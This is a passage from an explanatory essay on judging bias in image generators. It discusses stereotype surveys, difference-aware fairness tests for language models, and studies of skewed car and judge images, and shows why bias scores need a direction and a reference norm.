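| Demeaning depiction | Sexualised or ridiculed people | What each picture shows, and how members of the group see it |
| A dominant culture as the default | Unspecified places look American | The settings and objects in neutral images |

Most of the scores described so far measure only the first row. A generator can draw the right number of women and still sexualise them. Attempts to prevent one harm can also cause another. Wan and colleagues cite work suggesting that blocked prompts and other filters may help erase people who don't fit conventional gender categories.

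### Which differences count?

On the broadest view, any skew that the user didn't request is a bias. If someone asks for a doctor and always receives a man, the generator determines the doctor's gender for them, and a popular generator does this for many people. The rule is also easy to apply and doesn't require researchers to guess which associations matter.

Guesses about which associations are stereotypes are often poor. Wang, Bai and colleagues note in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (2024) that earlier researchers had treated links between women and cutlery, and between men and computer equipment, as stereotypes. Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects Americans stereotypically associate with men or women, with each person judging only some of the objects.

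| Object | Said it was stereotyped with women | Said it was stereotyped with men |
|---|---|---|
| Handbag | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Oven | 12 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Fork | 1 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Spoon | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Keyboard | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Truck | 0 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

More than half of respondents saw a stereotype in only 13 of the 80 objects, and nobody saw one in 18. The groups were small, so the result for keyboards is consistent with up to about 18% of people seeing a stereotype. But the survey is a good reason not to count every association between a group and an object as a harm. Treating all skews as biases avoids relying on the researchers' guesses, but it includes hundreds of differences that hardly anyone minds.

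A stricter view counts a visual difference as a harmful bias only if it departs from reality. Its main argument, also used for comparing images with the workforce, is that a picture that matches the facts doesn't misinform anyone, and changing it might.

However, the facts may themselves result from discrimination. Danks and London point out that a shortage of women in a profession is more suspicious than a shortage of men because of the history of discrimination against women at work. Checking that a group's share is accurate also doesn't assess how the pictures portray people. For many features, nobody has collected the facts. There are no official statistics on which colour of teddy bear Black people prefer, so this view can't be used to judge a generator that always makes theirs brown.

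The narrowest view treats a visual difference as a harmful bias only if it can be shown to cause harm. Calling an algorithm biased places moral demands on other people, such as correcting the algorithm or compensating its victims, and *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that these demands need a public justification. The narrow view is appealing partly because evidence of harm would provide a justification that people with different ideas of equality could accept. Requiring such evidence would also direct effort to the cases that matter most.

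Harm from pictures may build up over years and from many sources, so a short experiment can easily miss it. If proof of harm were required in every case, a generator that never draws a female judge would be excused until someone had measured the damage. People can also recognise some wrongs, such as a degrading caricature, without studying their effects.

Researchers can use an unrequested skew as a screen, because it is easy to compute and suggests where to look. To call the skew a bias in the moral sense, they also need to identify a norm that the images violate. Evidence of harm can then help them decide which biases to correct first.

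### When groups should look different

Equal treatment is the wrong norm for some prompts. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to recognise differences between groups. Their examples include the US military draft, which applies only to men, and casting the last emperor of China, a role for which Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them while ignoring all group differences.

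Bias tests fall into three types, according to what the correct answer depends on. A descriptive test has a factual answer, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. The answer to a normative test, such as whether a costume would be disrespectful, depends on a stated value. Correlation tests measure associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The prompts "The woman worked as..." and "a photo of a lawyer" are both correlation tests. Most bias scores for generators therefore have no correct value until researchers choose one.

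Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions for descriptive and normative tests. In half of them the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They calculate

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E).

For questions that call for a distinction between groups, A is the number of correct answers, B is the number that pick the wrong group, and C is the number that treat the groups alike. For questions where the model should treat the groups alike, D and E are the numbers of answers that favour one group or the other.

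Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions of the first type correctly and makes an unwarranted distinction in 200 of 1,000 questions of the second type. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800 = 0.75. A model that never distinguishes between groups has a difference awareness of zero.

They tested ten language models in late 2024, all now old. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. A model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so a single instruction couldn't produce the right behaviour in both kinds of case.

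A newer study, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), suggests that the problem may be easier to fix than it looked. It proposes that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Its method asks the model to identify any differences that matter in the context before deciding. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this did significantly better than asking for a decision directly.

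Both studies tested text, so the results may not carry over to images. But researchers could build the same test for image generators from two sets of prompts, one that calls for a particular group and one that doesn't. A generator that diversified every image would do badly on the first set, and one that always followed the stereotype would do badly on the second.

When a prompt leaves details unspecified, Wang, Phan and colleagues favour letting the user choose. Google Translate does this by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. An image generator could similarly return several pictures that differ in the unspecified details.

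### What people find harmful, and whether it changes them

Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish two ways a stereotype can hurt people. Experiential harm is the distress someone reports on seeing it. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. They tested both with errors in photo search, such as a search for "oven" that returns pictures of women with no oven.

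To measure pragmatic harm, the researchers randomly assigned 600 people to one of three pages of search results. On one page the errors reinforced a stereotype (women for "oven"), on another they violated it (men for "oven"), and on the third they were neutral (women for "bowl"). Participants imagined that the page was their own photo album and looked for a picture in it. The researchers then measured the participants' beliefs and attitudes and had them tag and caption images, a common job for online workers.

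No differences between the pages were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With about 200 people per page, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between two pages before that correction, and a smaller chance after it. The result is evidence against a large immediate effect but not against a small one, which could still matter if millions of people saw such images every day.

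The evidence for experiential harm is stronger. In one study, 100 people rated from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found different errors. In a larger study, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them, on the same scale. The table gives the difference in average ratings. A positive number means that errors reinforcing a stereotype were rated worse.

| Comparison | Participants | Women | Men |
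|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing minus neutral | 100 | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Reinforcing minus neutral | 300 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Reinforcing minus violating | 100 | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Reinforcing minus violating | 300 | +0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently rated the stereotypical errors as worse than the others. In the larger study, men were more bothered by errors that violated a stereotype, and the average difference across all participants was close to zero. An evaluator who looked only at that average would conclude that the gender involved in the error made no difference.

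Much of the men's reaction came from things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly associated with a man. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that this reaction may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and argue that, if so, developers should give it less weight. They found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and didn't measure either attitude, so the explanation is tentative. But the case shows why reported distress alone can't settle whether a difference is harmful, because deciding whose distress should count takes a moral judgement.

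People may also object to the same stereotype for different reasons. When participants explained why an association was harmful, 40% of the classifiable reasons were that it discouraged people from doing something, such as men from cooking. Another 26% were that it implied that people ought to behave a certain way, and 13% that it implied a bad trait.

These experiments used search errors, and people may react differently to generated pictures. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that earlier experiments with ordinary image search found that gender-biased results slightly shifted people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation, and reduced their sense of belonging. Other work found an effect on beliefs about obscure occupations such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Viewers have few existing beliefs about such jobs, so pictures may influence their views of these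 jobs more than their views of nurses and engineers.

Asking people whether something could be a bias is weaker evidence of harm. The crowd workers in the TIBET study judged most of GPT-3's proposed dimensions to be plausible biases, but that doesn't show that anyone would mind the resulting pictures. The coverage of GPT-3's list likewise measures how well it matched the workers' suggestions, not how many harms it included.

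### Five questions, four cases

An evaluator can work through five questions. Is the difference real, or could judge error or a small sample explain it? Which norm does it break? Who is affected, and how? Do the prompt or the facts justify the difference? What would correcting it make worse? Two people who disagree can compare their answers to see where they differ, even if the answers aren't combined into a score.

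If all 20 pictures of a dog show grass, the generator's preference for grass is clearly real, even in such a small sample. Open-ended methods such as MINETHEGAP can detect this, and the lack of variety is a fair criticism of the generator as a product. But the pictures don't portray any group of people badly, and a user who wants a dog on a sofa can ask for one.

An otherwise harmless skew in generated pictures can become harmful if a developer uses them as training data. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) discusses classifiers that may recognise a cow by the grassland behind it. Similarly, a dog detector trained only on generated pictures of dogs on lawns could miss a dog on a road.

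Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, showed women in about 3% of its images for "judge", while women made up 34% of US judges. Lyu and colleagues take both figures from a Bloomberg report. Sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap, because even in a sample of only 100 images, 3% would imply a true share below 9%. Labelling error is an equally poor explanation, because if the true share had been 34%, the labelling would have had to miss more than nine in ten of the women.

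Women appear in only 3% of the generator's pictures of judges, which is too few whether the norm is an even split or the 34% of American judges who are women. The choice of norm matters only for deciding whether to raise the share to 34% or to 50%. Nothing in the prompt called for a man, and showing more women would make the pictures more accurate. The harm is that women are under-represented in a position of authority. It is unproven that the pictures change anyone's beliefs about judges, but that is a weak reason to leave them alone when a correction has so little downside.

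In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked image generators for cars and seven other everyday objects for particular groups, with prompts such as "car for Black people, one product only, no people". An extended version of the study covers 8,000 images from five generators, with 20 images per prompt. GPT-4o judged the images, recording features such as colour and body type.

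GPT Image-1 always drew a sedan when the prompt named no group, but drew an SUV in 95% of its pictures for Black people. It always drew a white car for White people. One author checked 1,040 of the judge's labels and agreed with 92.3% of them, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain such large changes.

Choi and colleagues compare groups using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of images have the same mix of a feature and 1 when they have nothing in common. If every car for men were a sedan, and the cars for women were half sedans and half hatchbacks, the divergence would be 0.31. The body type of GPT Image-1's cars differed completely between men and women, with a divergence of 1.0, but much less between ethnic groups, with an average of 0.22.

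Like the absolute gap, the divergence can't be negative, so chance inflates it. The researchers checked for this by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times. In 269 of the 360 combinations of generator, object and group, the pictures differed from the neutral ones by more than chance would explain (p < 0.01). Stable Diffusion XL's pictures for young adults had an average divergence of 0.20 from its neutral ones, but the difference was not significant at this level for any of the eight objects. A divergence of 0.2 can therefore be mostly noise, at least for a generator whose pictures vary a lot.

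This weakens the study's claim that neutral objects most resemble those for middle-aged and White people. Those groups had the lowest average divergences, 0.222 and 0.234, but the highest average was only 0.302. GPT Image-1's neutral cars were closer to its cars for Asian people (0.314) than to those for White people (0.344).

Another headline figure is that 26.6% of combinations had the same feature in all 20 images. This shouldn't be read as a rate of stereotyping, because the features include whether any text is visible, and text may be absent from every picture for reasons unrelated to the group. Qwen-Image drew silver cars in all 20 pictures for Asian people, which the study lists as a stereotyped output, but 95% of the generator's cars for neutral prompts were silver too.

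The colour results are also ambiguous because "White" and "Black" are names of colours. Qwen-Image drew only white cars for White people and only black backpacks for Black people. It may have applied the colour word to the object instead of reproducing a stereotype about people's taste, though this can't explain the SUVs. Repeating the test with phrases such as "people of European descent" would help to separate the two explanations.

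It is also harder to say which norm the car images violate, because the prompt asks for a car for a particular group. Choi and colleagues accept that group differences aren't always a problem and that real preferences may differ. They object to exaggeration, but they haven't measured it, because they don't compare the images with data on what people buy. Some differences are useful. GPT Image-1 gave large keys to 75% of its laptops for elderly people, which might be what the user wanted. And when "cup for women" produced menstrual cups, the generator may have used another meaning of an ambiguous phrase.

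However, a car's function doesn't depend on its owner's ethnicity, so there is no similar justification for showing every Black customer with an SUV. Someone using these images in advertisements could end up stereotyping the whole group. The evidence for this harm is most convincing where nearly every picture for the group shows the same kind of car.

Correcting visual differences has a drawback here. Choi and colleagues tested three generators after adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas. The next table shows the changes in the difference between groups and in uniformity, which measures how alike the pictures within a group are.

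| Generator | Difference between groups | Uniformity within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

Only Flux 2 Pro became both fairer and more varied. GPT Image-1 reduced the difference between men and women partly by drawing nearly the same car for everybody. The average change in uniformity wasn't statistically significant, so the loss of variety is less certain than the reduction in group differences. A developer should still measure both variety and group differences, since a generator that drew the same grey car for every user would have no difference between groups.

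In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues treat this as a failure to tell fair differentiation from prejudice, while Wan and colleagues treat it as a result of applying one remedy to every prompt. Earlier experiments had found a similar problem on a smaller scale, when instructions to be fair made generators "overshoot" and produce the opposite imbalance.

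The relevant norm is historical accuracy. A request for Nazi soldiers should produce people who could plausibly have been Nazi soldiers, so an even racial mix is an error even though the prompt didn't specify a race. The pictures misinform viewers about a regime that persecuted people for their race, and they can offend members of the persecuted groups by showing people like them in Nazi uniform. Turning off all diversification would fix these pictures but could bring back the male judges. A better correction would vary people's appearance only where the prompt and the facts leave it open, which is harder for the generator.

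### Why a score needs a direction and a context

The absolute gap ignores which group is in the majority, and the Gemini pictures also show why this matters. The table compares invented sets of 20 judges.

| Men / women | Absolute gap | Signed score | Women compared with 34% of US judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 / 1 | 0.9 | +0.9 | 29 points too few |
| 13 / 7 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 1 point too many |
| 10 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 points too many |
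| 1 / 19 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 61 points too many |

A developer who overcorrected from 19 men to 19 women would see no change in the absolute gap and might conclude that the correction had done nothing. The signed score would change sign. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same limitation. If a generator switched from black cars for men and pink cars for women to the opposite, the divergence would stay at 1.

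Adding a sign isn't enough for historical prompts, because the signed score still treats an even split as ideal. If the reference is equal shares for each racial group, 20 accurate pictures of Nazi soldiers would get the worst possible score, and an even mix of races would get a perfect one. Tuning a generator to improve that score would train it to repeat Gemini's mistake. The evaluator has to set a separate reference for these prompts, or leave them out of the average and check them for accuracy instead.
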